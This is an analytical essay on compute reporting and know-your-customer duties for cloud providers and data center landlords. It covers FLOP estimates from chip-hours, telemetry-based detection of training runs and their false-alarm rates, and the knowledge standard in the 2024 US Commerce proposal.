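# Compute reporting duties for providers that cannot see how their chips are used

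## What a compute provider can see, and what it cannot

Compute reporting duties require companies that sell or rent computing power to tell a government about customers who use, or could use, a great deal of it. Some also require the company to check who the customer is, or to obtain a licence before serving them. Governments have written most of these rules with the training of very large AI models in mind.

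"Compute" means both computing power and the total number of arithmetic operations a job uses. A compute provider is a company that rents out computing power, such as a cloud company or the operator of a data center full of AI chips. It usually sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning the customer rents raw machines and runs its own software on them. The provider therefore knows what it has rented out but often knows very little about what the software does.

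In training, machines run a large body of text or images through a model, measure its errors and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, which are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Training thresholds are set on the total FLOP used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26.

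In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give four reasons to count the operations used in training. Training compute has tracked what models can do. Developers can estimate it before releasing a model, or before starting to train. Outsiders, including compute providers, may be able to check the figure without reading any code. Training compute also tracks cost, so the burden falls on companies with a lot of money. The researchers concede that the link with capability has loosened, because developers now get more out of each operation and use more operations after the main training run. They would use the count only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models.

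Compute providers are involved because of the claim about outside checking. That claim needs some care, because a training threshold applies to a model, while a provider keeps its records by customer.

### From the chip maker to the final user

Several companies are usually involved in supplying an AI chip before anyone trains anything on it. A chip maker such as NVIDIA sells to server suppliers, who build the chips into machines and racks. The racks go into a data center, often owned by a landlord who rents out floor space, power and cooling. A cloud company operates the machines and rents them by the hour. Some of its customers are resellers, who rent that capacity to others. The final user writes or installs the code. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centers and runs a cloud.

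| Link | What it supplies | What it normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chips | Type and number of chips, first buyer |
| Server supplier | Servers, racks, networking | Chips per order, how they connect, delivery address |
| Data center landlord | Space, power, cooling | Megawatts, floor space, name of the tenant |
| Cloud company | Chip-hours | Account names, payment details, chip type and hours, some readings from the machines |
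| Reseller | Capacity rented from a cloud company | Account names and payment details of its own customers |
| Final user | Code and data | What the job is and what it is for |

A chip maker can see little of what happens to a chip after selling it. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) compared what a government can control through chip sales and through the cloud. They found that chip sales give it limited control over who uses a chip, reaching only to the first sale, and no control over how the chip is used. For the cloud, they rated both kinds of control as "possible". That rating is generous for end use, meaning what the computing power is finally for, because it rests on the provider's view of the volume of use, which is evidence of a project's scale rather than its purpose. Heim and Egan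 add that a customer's own account of its purpose is hard to verify.

A landlord can see even less. NVIDIA lists a maximum power draw of 700 watts for its H100, a chip that many large training runs have used, so 4,000 of them can draw 2.8 megawatts, not counting networking or cooling. The landlord can make a fair guess at the size of the tenant's installation from the electricity meter. But the tenant may be a cloud company with hundreds of customers, and the landlord has no dealings with any of them.

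Apart from the user, the cloud provider can see the most about how its chips are used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers collect, based on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six of them. All of them hold customer information such as names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, much of which customers can fake. They also hold billing records of which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours, which the customer can hardly falsify. To keep the service healthy, providers collect data on power consumption and network traffic between machines, and some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Providers therefore have more reliable records of how much compute a customer used than of who the customer is, which is a problem for any rule that needs both.

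Providers do not normally collect customers' code, data or training settings, because customers with valuable models want privacy. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware isolates a job so that even the machine's operator cannot see its contents. NVIDIA has built this feature into the H100.

### From a contract to a number of operations

Cloud companies bill in chip-hours, one chip for one hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued for thresholds in total operations partly because providers can convert chip-hours into operations easily. The conversion is one line:

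total FLOP = chips × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give developers the same formula for estimating their own training compute. A provider can find the number of chips and the number of seconds in the contract, and the peak speed in the manufacturer's datasheet. It cannot find utilisation, the share of that peak the job actually achieves, in either document.

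A provider that calculated compute from the headline speed on NVIDIA's H100 datasheet would double every customer's total. NVIDIA lists the chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but notes in a footnote that this speed assumes sparsity, which means setting half the parameters to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip them. The ordinary "dense" speed is about 989 trillion, which the Commission uses in a worked example.

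A customer who reserves 4,000 H100 chips for 90 days buys 8.64 million chip-hours, which would cost about $43 million at the $5 an hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023. Running at full speed for all 7,776,000 seconds, the chips could deliver at most about 3.1×10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, three times the European threshold. No real job runs at full speed, because chips have to wait for data from memory and for each other.

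| Utilisation, as a share of the dense 16-bit peak | Total over 90 days | Against a 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ceiling) | 3.1×10^25 | Above |
| 40% | 1.2×10^25 | Above |
| 30% | 9.2×10^24 | Below |
| 21% | 6.5×10^24 | Below |

The contract crosses the threshold at a utilisation of about 32.5%, and actual training runs fall on both sides of that figure. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% on H100 clusters, according to figures cited in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, or 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. The Beam result comes from a different chip and set-up, so it may not apply to an H100 cluster. Still, a provider would place this customer above the threshold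 if it assumed Llama's utilisation and below it if it assumed Beam's, and nothing in the contract would show which assumption was wrong.

Lower precision raises the maximum again, because a chip can do more operations a second when it uses fewer bits to represent each number. In 8-bit arithmetic the H100's dense peak is about 1,979 trillion operations a second, so the same 4,000 chips over the same 90 days could deliver up to 6.2×10^25 FLOP. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a job that reached 20% of the 8-bit peak would count for as much as one that reached 40% of the 16-bit peak.

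Newer chips go further and support 4-bit arithmetic. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training against the chip's 16-bit peak and warns that utilisation measured this way can exceed 100%. A provider therefore cannot treat a total computed from the 16-bit speed as a ceiling unless it knows that the customer stayed in 16-bit. When formats mix on the same chips, Erben and colleagues suggest using the smallest number format as a conservative baseline, and accept that this may overstate the total.

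The ceiling's one solid use is to clear small customers. With fewer than about 650 H100s for 90 days, a customer cannot reach 10^25 on that contract even if every chip runs at its dense 8-bit peak throughout. A customer who trains one model in 16-bit at a low 20% utilisation needs about 6,500 chips to reach it in the same period. Between those two sizes, chip count and contract length alone do not show whether a customer reached 10^25. For a 10^26 threshold, both sizes are ten times larger, and the 4,000-chip contract is too small to reach the threshold even at its 8-bit ceiling. Heim and Egan estimated that a 10^26 run would take at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation and cost about $350 million. Few customers are that large, and a provider will have negotiated with each of them.

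A developer has a second way to count training compute. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments that make up the text). Erben and colleagues found that the two methods usually give similar answers, within a factor of two at worst. The provider cannot use this second method because it has no record of the parameter or token counts, which are trade secrets.

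### Five unknowns

A provider's ordinary contract and billing records lack five facts: utilisation, purpose, whether the capacity served one run or many, what the customer rents elsewhere, and who the customer's own customers are. Better monitoring would supply the utilisation data and resolve part of the uncertainty about runs, but not the other three facts.

Providers operate the machines, so they can measure utilisation with a good enough meter, but the common one is inadequate. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that the standard reading of how busy a chip is can stay high while useful arithmetic drops, because the chip is busy moving data. Chips also contain counters that record the instructions they execute, though reading them may require the manufacturer's own tool. The standard reading also cannot separate two jobs on one chip, such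 as training in 16-bit and inference in 8-bit. Heim and Egan note that different customers seldom share an AI chip, which reduces this problem.

Even a perfect counter would slightly overstate training compute, because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, and the Commission excludes this recomputation from its definition. That is a small problem compared with the present one, and the Commission already accepts developers' estimates that are accurate to within 30%. For the 4,000-chip customer at 40% utilisation, that margin runs from about 8.6×10^24 to 1.6×10^25, so even an honest developer with complete logs may not know for certain whether it is above the threshold.

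A provider has a harder time telling what its chips are being used for. The same chips can train a model, serve a finished one to the public, or simulate the weather. Traffic and power readings offer clues, but the legal category can depend on what happens after the computation is finished. Suppose a customer uses a model to write 100 practice texts and keeps the best ten for training another model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the operations used to write all 100 count as training compute. Those operations need not count if the customer makes the texts public, or if the customer wrote them to test the model for faults. The operations could be identical in all three cases, so no instrument attached to the chip could tell them apart, and the provider has to ask the customer.

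Thresholds apply to each model separately, so it matters whether a contract served one training run or many. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model with 70 billion parameters, estimates its main training run at 6.74×10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. At 44% utilisation, the 4,000-chip contract would have room for two such runs. The customer's total would then be about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, though neither model would have crossed it. This is why Heim, Fist and colleagues treat a customer's total as an upper bound on any single job.

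A better meter would make it much easier to tell which machines are working on the same run, because those machines constantly exchange data and the provider can observe the exchange. But it would not show whether a run that began in March started from a model the customer saved in January. The Commission counts the earlier training when a developer builds on existing parameters, so calculating the legal total requires this history, which is in the customer's files.

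A provider cannot meter the chips a customer rents elsewhere. If the same customer had rented 2,000 chips from each of two companies, each company would have calculated about 6×10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation and seen nothing remarkable, though the total would still have been 1.2×10^25. Some customers may divide their work this way to stay under a threshold, and others because no single provider had 4,000 chips free. The upper bound in the previous paragraphs therefore applies only to one provider's share of the work. To learn the total, the provider must get information from the customer or from competing providers, which have commercial reasons to keep their customer lists private and must also consider antitrust law.

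The cloud company also cannot see who its customer's own customers are. Suppose the company that reserved the 4,000 chips is a reseller. It may have rented them in small lots to fifty start-ups or passed the whole block to a single laboratory, and the cloud company would send it the same invoice in either case. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, the duty to establish who a customer is and often who owns it, is some help against shell companies, and Heim and Egan recommend collecting the names of owners and key staff for that reason. But the cloud company can confirm every shareholder of an honest reseller and still not know who is running the job. Traffic readings might suggest that all 4,000 chips are working on one task, but they would not identify who is running it. The reseller has that information, so a rule that depends on it must either bind the reseller directly or rely on an attestation,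 a signed statement that the cloud company has little means of checking.

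## How much a provider can infer about a customer's workload

Providers also take readings from their machines, which may answer questions that contracts and billing records cannot. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, argues that a provider can learn, without opening a customer's code or data, what type of job the customer is running and how much compute it has consumed. If this is right, a law could require providers to report more than invoices, and providers would have a weaker case when they claim not to know what their customers are doing.

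They rated counting compute as "feasible" and telling job types apart as "likely feasible" for large-scale inference and pre-training. (Pre-training is the long first stage of training, before developers refine the model.) They thought providers could not yet check finer details, such as which dataset a customer used, without reading the customer's files.

### What each signal can distinguish

| Signal | What it helps to tell apart | Main weakness |
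|---|---|---|
| Chip type, number and hours billed | Customers who could have trained a very large model from those who could not | Shows capacity, not what the customer did with it |
| Power use | Busy chips from idle ones | Does not rise in proportion to operations |
| Traffic between machines | One large job from many small ones | May leave the type of job unknown |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Self-contained jobs from those involving outside users or machines | Shows volume and timing only |
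| Activity of cores and memory | Jobs heavy in arithmetic from jobs that mostly move data | Training and inference can each do either |
| Code, data and settings | Nearly everything a regulator might ask | Providers do not normally collect them |

A provider can infer little from any single row, so Heim and colleagues would combine them. They expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic patterns between machines and little traffic to the internet.

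Traffic between machines can help a provider distinguish training from inference. In training, groups of chips each process a different batch of data, then combine their corrections to the model's parameters, called gradients, before continuing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inference has no such step, because each batch of users' questions is independent of the next. All the chips in a training run also start and stop together, so the run can be visible in the data center's power draw. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, power draw across the data center swung suddenly by tens of megawatts.

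Operators already sort jobs by readings like these for their own purposes. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) divides the jobs on a working cluster into those limited by arithmetic and those limited by memory, which helps users reserve the right number of chips. This division does not match the legal distinction between training and inference. Inference can fall into either category, because a language model is limited mainly by arithmetic when it reads a prompt and mainly by memory when it writes the answer. A provider that wants to know whether a job is training has to build and test a classifier for that purpose.

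### What the experiments tested

Heim and colleagues supported their case with a classifier that had reached 95% accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. That figure is less relevant than it looks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) had set up the task as a public competition in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, with 3,430 labelled jobs on NVIDIA V100 chips. Entrants received about a minute of readings from each chip, including power, temperature and memory use, and had to identify which of 26 neural networks was running. The organisers' own best accuracy was 93% on a minute from the middle of the job but only 83% on the opening minute, perhaps because loading data looks much the same whatever the network.

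Every labelled job in the competition was AI training, so the classifiers were not tested on distinguishing training from inference. They could even distinguish one image-recognition network from another using ordinary readings, but the networks were tiny by present standards.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine standard counters once a second on nine models of NVIDIA chip. They collected 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and labelled 3.06% of the non-training samples as training. They had disguised some of the training runs, and disguises that were new to the classifier could lower its accuracy considerably.

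This is good evidence that a provider can recognise training on machines it controls, using readings that take almost no resources to collect. The classifier also worked on chip models missing from its training data, if that data covered a variety of others. A classifier trained on a single consumer chip often did worse than chance on data center chips. However, the largest set-up had eight chips. The 4,000-chip contract in the previous section is 500 times larger, and a frontier run is larger still.

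In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified workloads without using the chip's own counters. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work, and was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, which writes new values into the model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete update, but a provider sampling a customer's job at random could get a short trace that fell between two updates and lacked that sign. The models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, and the training was fine-tuning, which adjusts an already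 trained model.

Nobody has yet published a comparable test on a real frontier run, and the evidence for whole facilities is thinner still. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, and described one as necessary before regulators could rely on the method. That October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) estimated a rate from simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method looks for a pattern typical of training, in which power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility and did not check their own model of inference power against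 measured traces, so the 1% rate holds only if real inference behaves like the model.

Another approach does not require knowing what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an operator's declared work, then flagged anything that differed from the recording. On one H200 running a model of 168 million parameters, this caught at least 99.9% of training samples and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate on each of 4,000 chips, a provider would face about 450 false alarms an hour, although it could reduce that number by treating chips on the same job as one.

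The method suits a customer whose work never changes. When Kimpson left the idle state out of the recording of permitted work, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A provider would have to record a cloud customer's permitted work again whenever the customer installed a new model or rewrote its software, even if the customer was doing nothing reportable.

### Why 95% accuracy can mean mostly false alarms

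Heim and colleagues doubted that workloads could be classified as accurately in a commercial cloud as in the laboratory, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few types of hardware and with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Rahman and Tajdari have since tested more types of hardware, but they also ran their own jobs. Heim and colleagues also warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

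Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are reportable training runs. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of job would flag 95 of the reportable runs and miss five. It would also flag 5% of the other 9,900 jobs, which is 495. If the provider reported every flagged job, it would file 590 reports, and only about 16% of them would concern reportable runs.

The percentage of alarms that would be correct depends heavily on how rare reportable runs are among the jobs the provider tests. The table gives this percentage at three levels of rarity, using the 95% classifier and the error rates from two of the 2026 experiments.

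| Error rates | 1 job in 1,000 reportable | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right on both kinds | 2% | 16% | 68% |
| Rahman and Tajdari: 98.9% caught, 3.06% false alarms | 3% | 25% | 78% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated: 96% caught, 1% false alarms | 9% | 49% | 91% |

The two lower rows overstate how well a provider could identify reportable training, because those experiments measured how well a method detects any training, and most training is far too small to report. Rahman and Tajdari would count flagging a start-up that fine-tunes a model on eight chips as a correct detection, but under a 10^26 threshold it would be a false alarm. The provider still has to estimate the number of operations, which involves the utilisation problems described earlier.

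Moving from the left of the table to the right helps more than a better classifier does. A provider can make that move with billing records alone, by testing only customers who have rented enough chips for long enough to cross the threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend this kind of filter. In their scheme, the provider first lists which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model efficiently. It then verifies the identity of anyone who wants one, asks what they intend to do, and uses the classifier to check the answer. If the result is inconclusive, the provider investigates further. An alarm therefore leads to an inquiry instead of going straight to the government. I think this is the only defensible way to use a classifier with error rates like these.

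Longer observation also helps, up to a point. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate applies to 30-second samples, and a 90-day contract contains 259,200 of them. At that rate, a customer who only served a finished model would produce about 7,900 samples that looked like training. If the errors were random, the provider could filter them out by requiring most of a day's samples to agree.

Some errors will not be random, though. Kimpson and colleagues note that their method detects a regular cycle of work but cannot establish that the work is training. A customer who runs a large batch of test questions through a model overnight may produce the same cycle, and so may a group of machines that only processes prompts under steady load. The method would keep flagging these workloads for as long as they ran, so more hours of data would only make the provider more confident in the wrong conclusion.

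The provider can also decide how much evidence it needs before it classifies a job as training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms so that it misses fewer cases, and a commercial provider to accept more missed cases so that it doesn't flag paying customers. A legal duty could reverse the provider's preference. If the law penalizes missed reports but not needless ones, a cautious provider will require less evidence, and the share of its reports that are correct will fall further.

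### Training that looks like inference

All of this assumes that training and inference are visibly different activities, which is less true of reinforcement learning. In this stage of development, a language model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely. Generating the answers uses the same operations as serving a customer, and the developer may do it on separate machines that never update parameters.

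When a developer trains a model on its own answers, writing those answers can take up much of the computation. Rahman and Tajdari give the usual rule that computing the corrections takes twice as many operations as running the model forward, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as many operations as writing it. If the developer trains on every answer, writing accounts for roughly a quarter of the operations. If it trains on only one answer in ten, writing accounts for roughly 77%. Writing's share of the chip-hours would probably be higher, because chips writing text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

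A classifier that correctly judged each chip by its current activity would label most of a reinforcement learning project as inference. The European Commission counts the text generation in such a project as training compute, so a technically correct label could lead to the wrong legal answer. Traffic between the machines that generate text and those that update the model might help the provider identify the work as training. None of the four 2026 experiments lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, so there is no measured error rate for this case.

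When training is spread over several sites, a provider can still recognise the work as training because the chips at each site compute corrections to the model, but it cannot tell how large the whole run is. It can see large transfers to another data center, and Heim and colleagues suggest using such traffic to find out whether outside machines took part. The provider still cannot measure how much computing another company's chips did.

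Training split across distant sites also does not fit the profile of a frontier run as a self-contained job with little outside traffic. Links between distant sites are slower than those inside a building, so developers have a reason to combine corrections to the model less often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training may make the traffic test ineffective. The simulated power test also depends on all the chips working in step, and Kimpson and colleagues did not try it on training where they don't.

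### Facts a provider cannot see, may not look at, or never receives

The claim that a provider cannot see a customer's workload can describe three different situations. A law that treats them alike will require some companies to report information they cannot get and will excuse others too easily.

Some facts leave no distinctive trace in the provider's machines, such as how a piece of text is later used or what work is done on another company's chips, so the provider has to ask the customer. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove particular facts, such as which dataset they used, without handing over their files, but Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

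A cloud provider could learn other facts because it controls the machines that hold its customers' code, but it has promised not to look. According to Heim and colleagues, companies will not open customer data without permission unless they must to maintain the cluster or the law compels them. Many also audit their own employees' access. This limit is contractual, and a legislature can change it, subject to privacy law on disclosing customer records. The change would burden customers with valuable models, who might move to a provider in another country.

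Readings from the machines don't fit clearly into either the data providers may collect or the data they have promised to leave alone. Heim and colleagues regard them as essentially metadata, meaning information about a job rather than its contents. They think providers could collect the readings under terms much like the present ones, if those terms explain what happens to the data. *Penrose* (2025) gives a reason for more caution. It proposes a system for gathering performance data from chips around the world, and encrypts the data before combining it because performance counters can accurately reveal which application is running. In the MIT competition, a minute of readings was usually enough to identify the network, which suggests that the concern is reasonable.

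A university cluster shows how the contractual limit works in practice. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) draws on readings taken every second from a large academic system that ran both training and inference, matched to the names of users' jobs. The equipment for close monitoring was already in place, but the researchers told the cluster's senior users about the study and let anyone opt out. An opt-out is a sensible courtesy in research, but a reporting duty could not work with one because the customers with the most to report would have the most reason to use it.

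A landlord that rents out only space and power receives no information about the tenant's workload, because the tenant owns the machines and runs the software that reads their counters. The landlord has no customer files or logs, so removing a confidentiality clause would not give it any new information.

Simulations by Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a provider could learn something about a tenant's workload from the electricity supply. Their method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that records consumption every fifteen minutes, as many billing meters do, would completely smooth away the rhythm in power use that the method relies on. Batteries or other equipment that the site uses to steady its demand on the grid might do the same, unless there were also a meter on the tenant's side of that equipment.

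Even with the right meter, a landlord would learn only that the building probably contained a large job that cycled the way training does. Kimpson and colleagues say that total energy gives only a weak limit on the amount of computation when an operator may be hiding something. A government that wanted to know the amount of computation, or the name of the tenant's customer, would have to place the reporting duty on the tenant or require the tenant to tell the landlord.

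## The 2024 US cloud proposal and the test of provider knowledge

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers who train certain large AI models on their machines. A provider would have to report only if it had "knowledge" of the transaction, but the draft left unclear what a provider knows from a large contract alone.

### From rented servers to training runs

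The proposal grew out of a measure against foreign hackers, who rent American servers, use them briefly and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department asked for comments that September, received 21, and published a draft more than two years later.

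In October 2023 Egan and Heim suggested using the same order to oversee AI development. They proposed adapting the KYC checks used in banking, with light checks for all IaaS customers and thorough ones for customers whose rented compute passed a threshold. They suggested setting the threshold at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would then establish who owned and managed the customer and ask in general terms what the compute was for. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

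Under this scheme, the provider would report only customers who matched a government-written "high-risk" profile, such as companies on US trade blacklists or with no clear source of funds. Other customers could pass the threshold without being reported. The scheme could work without verifying a customer's stated purpose, because the provider would use its own billing records to decide when to start its checks.

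Billing records can overstate the size of a training run because they measure a developer's total compute use. Egan and Heim note that this total can be two to four times the compute of the training run, because developers try things repeatedly before they get a model they want. A customer billed for 10^26 operations may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5×10^25 to 5×10^25.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require a report when a foreign person deals with a US provider "to train" a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The requirement therefore depended on the customer's purpose, which a provider's invoices do not record. The order also led to separate reporting by developers and the owners of large clusters.

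### The reporting duty, step by step

Commerce proposed the identity checks and the training reports together in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal would apply to US companies of any size that offer IaaS, including US resellers. Foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies would not count as US providers.

A provider would have to report whenever it had knowledge of a "covered transaction", meaning one by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity. A transaction could also become covered later if the arrangements changed so that it could result in such training.

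Commerce took its definition of knowledge from US export rules. Knowledge includes certainty or near certainty that something is true or will happen, and awareness of a high probability that it is or will. The government can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning the facts. Commerce's explanation of the penalties described a violation as failing to report a transaction that the provider "knows or should know" about, which could cover mere carelessness.

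The proposal's definition of a covered model also depends on facts that the provider does not have. It covers any model that meets the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", or has other "technical parameters of concern", and that could help with activities ranging from finding software flaws to spreading disinformation. A dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. A provider has no record of the parameter count and cannot test a model that the customer has not yet trained.

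Commerce planned to publish technical conditions later that would settle which models counted, and said these might include the compute used in pre-training. The draft itself contained no number. Order 14110 had supplied a temporary test, under which a model counted if it met two conditions:

- its training required more than 10^26 operations;
- it was trained on a cluster in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second.

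The second condition would have excluded some very large runs. At the H100's dense 8-bit peak, a cluster needs about 50,500 chips to reach 10^20 operations a second. A developer with 60,000 chips in one building would meet the condition, but would not if it split them evenly between two buildings, even if all 60,000 worked on one model.

The provider would have 15 days to file its report. Under the draft, this period starts when a covered transaction occurs "or" when the provider has knowledge of it, but the draft does not specify which date governs if they differ. A provider that learned of a training run two months into a contract might already have missed its deadline.

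A report would contain much more than a name. The table compares what the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to collect with what a provider normally has.

| Item in the report | Who normally has it |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, owners, payment details and IP addresses | Provider, if its identity checks worked |
| Model of AI chip | Provider |
| Estimated operations in the training run | Customer; the provider can calculate a ceiling |
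| Expected start and end of the run | Customer; the provider has the contract dates |
| Protection of the trained parameters, and serious breaches in the past four years | Mostly the customer |

The person filing would have to certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete". Commerce estimated that a report would take twenty minutes on average. That is plausible if the report covers only the customer's identity and the existence of a run, as Commerce summarised it in its introduction. It is much too short if the provider must also get an estimate of the operations and a four-year history of security breaches from a customer who may not want to give them.

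The draft extended the duty to foreign resellers through contracts. A US provider would have to require each foreign reseller to identify its own customers and to report covered transactions to the provider within 15 days. The provider would then forward the report to Commerce. If a reseller failed to comply, the provider would have to ask for evidence that the reseller had fixed the problem, and suspend the reseller's service if it had not.

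This partly solves the problem of the cloud company that cannot see its customer's customers, because the reseller deals with them directly. But the deadlines conflict, because the provider must forward the report within 30 days of the transaction, even if the reseller takes longer than that to learn that its customer is training a covered model. If a reseller signs a contract on 1 March and discovers the training on 20 April, it has until 5 May to tell the provider, whose own deadline was 31 March.

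The duty may not cover longer chains of resellers. Commerce's introduction describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider, which would leave out a company that rents capacity from the reseller and rents it out again. But the definition in the draft regulation does not specify whose account it must be, so it could include that company.

### One contract, two readings

Suppose a foreign company reserves 60,000 H100 chips in one data center for 60 days without telling the provider anything about its plans. At $5 a chip-hour, this would cost $432 million. The chips could perform at most 3.1×10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so the customer would pass 10^26 if it used about 32.5% of that capacity. The cluster is also fast enough to meet the order's temporary test.

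On a capacity reading, the provider must report, because the contract makes a covered training run possible and so "could result" in one. The knowledge requirement adds almost nothing to this test, since a provider has signed the contract and nearly always knows how much compute it has rented out.

Under an awareness reading, the provider does not have to report until it knows, or thinks it highly probable, that this customer will train a covered model. "Could result" would then cover uncertainty about the outcome of the training, such as whether the finished model will be capable enough to be covered.

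The draft's wording favours the capacity reading. The knowledge test concerns covered transactions, and a transaction is covered if it "could result" in training. Commerce also wrote in its introduction that providers would report transactions that "could allow" a foreign person to train such a model.

The proposal's examples favour the awareness reading. In one, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model whose specifications meet the conditions. In another, a US company invests in a foreign one partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train a covered model. In the other two, the US company trains the model on the foreign company's behalf. In all four, the provider has information about the model or the customer's intentions, and none is a contract for chips alone. The contents of the report also fit this reading better,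 because a provider can hardly describe a training run that it only thinks is possible.

| What the provider has learned | Capacity reading | Awareness reading |
|---|---|---|
| Only the contract | Report | Unclear |
| The customer says it will serve a finished model | Report | No report, unless the provider has reason to doubt it |
| The customer says it will train a model with 5×10^25 operations | Report | No report, with the same exception |
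| Readings from most of the chips have looked like training for weeks | Report | Probably report |
| The customer says it will train a model with 2×10^26 operations | Report | Report |

Nothing the provider learns from the customer changes the answer under the capacity reading. The awareness reading leaves the provider in the first row in a difficult position, because the draft puts no figure on "high probability". The size of the order alone may be enough to create knowledge if nine in ten customers of this size train frontier models, but not if most of them serve finished models to the public. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall either far below a frontier threshold or well above it, which would make size a good clue, but they were writing about training and left large-scale inference out of their proposal.

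The capacity reading leads to too many reports and the awareness reading to too few. Suppose ten foreign customers hold contracts like this one, four of them train covered models, and two of those four tell the provider. Under the capacity reading, the provider files ten reports, and the government has to sort out the six about customers who did nothing reportable. Under the awareness reading, if size alone is not enough to show awareness, the provider files two reports, and the government does not learn of the other two training runs.

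The provider also faces a risk under both readings. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, which would be $864 million for this contract. A provider unsure which reading applies might therefore report to be safe, but it would have to certify details of a training run that may not exist.

The capacity reading is easier to comply with, because a provider can tell from its own records whether it must report. It would also exempt short contracts. Nine days on the same 60,000 chips could not produce 10^26 operations even at the dense 8-bit peak, though the contract would become reportable if the customer extended it to 60 days. But Commerce would have needed to ask for a different report, limited to the contract and the customer's identity, and treat it as a reason to inquire further.

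### The incentive not to ask

The awareness reading gives a provider a reason to avoid learning what its customers are doing. If the provider asks and a customer describes a covered training run, the provider must file a report that it might have avoided by not asking. Asking may also annoy the customer, who could rent from a competitor that asks fewer questions.

A provider has a reason to ask a customer about training if it expects to hear "we are only serving a finished model," because that answer is evidence that the provider had no knowledge of training. If it suspects training, it has a reason not to ask. Providers could therefore collect many reassuring attestations from customers who were never a concern.

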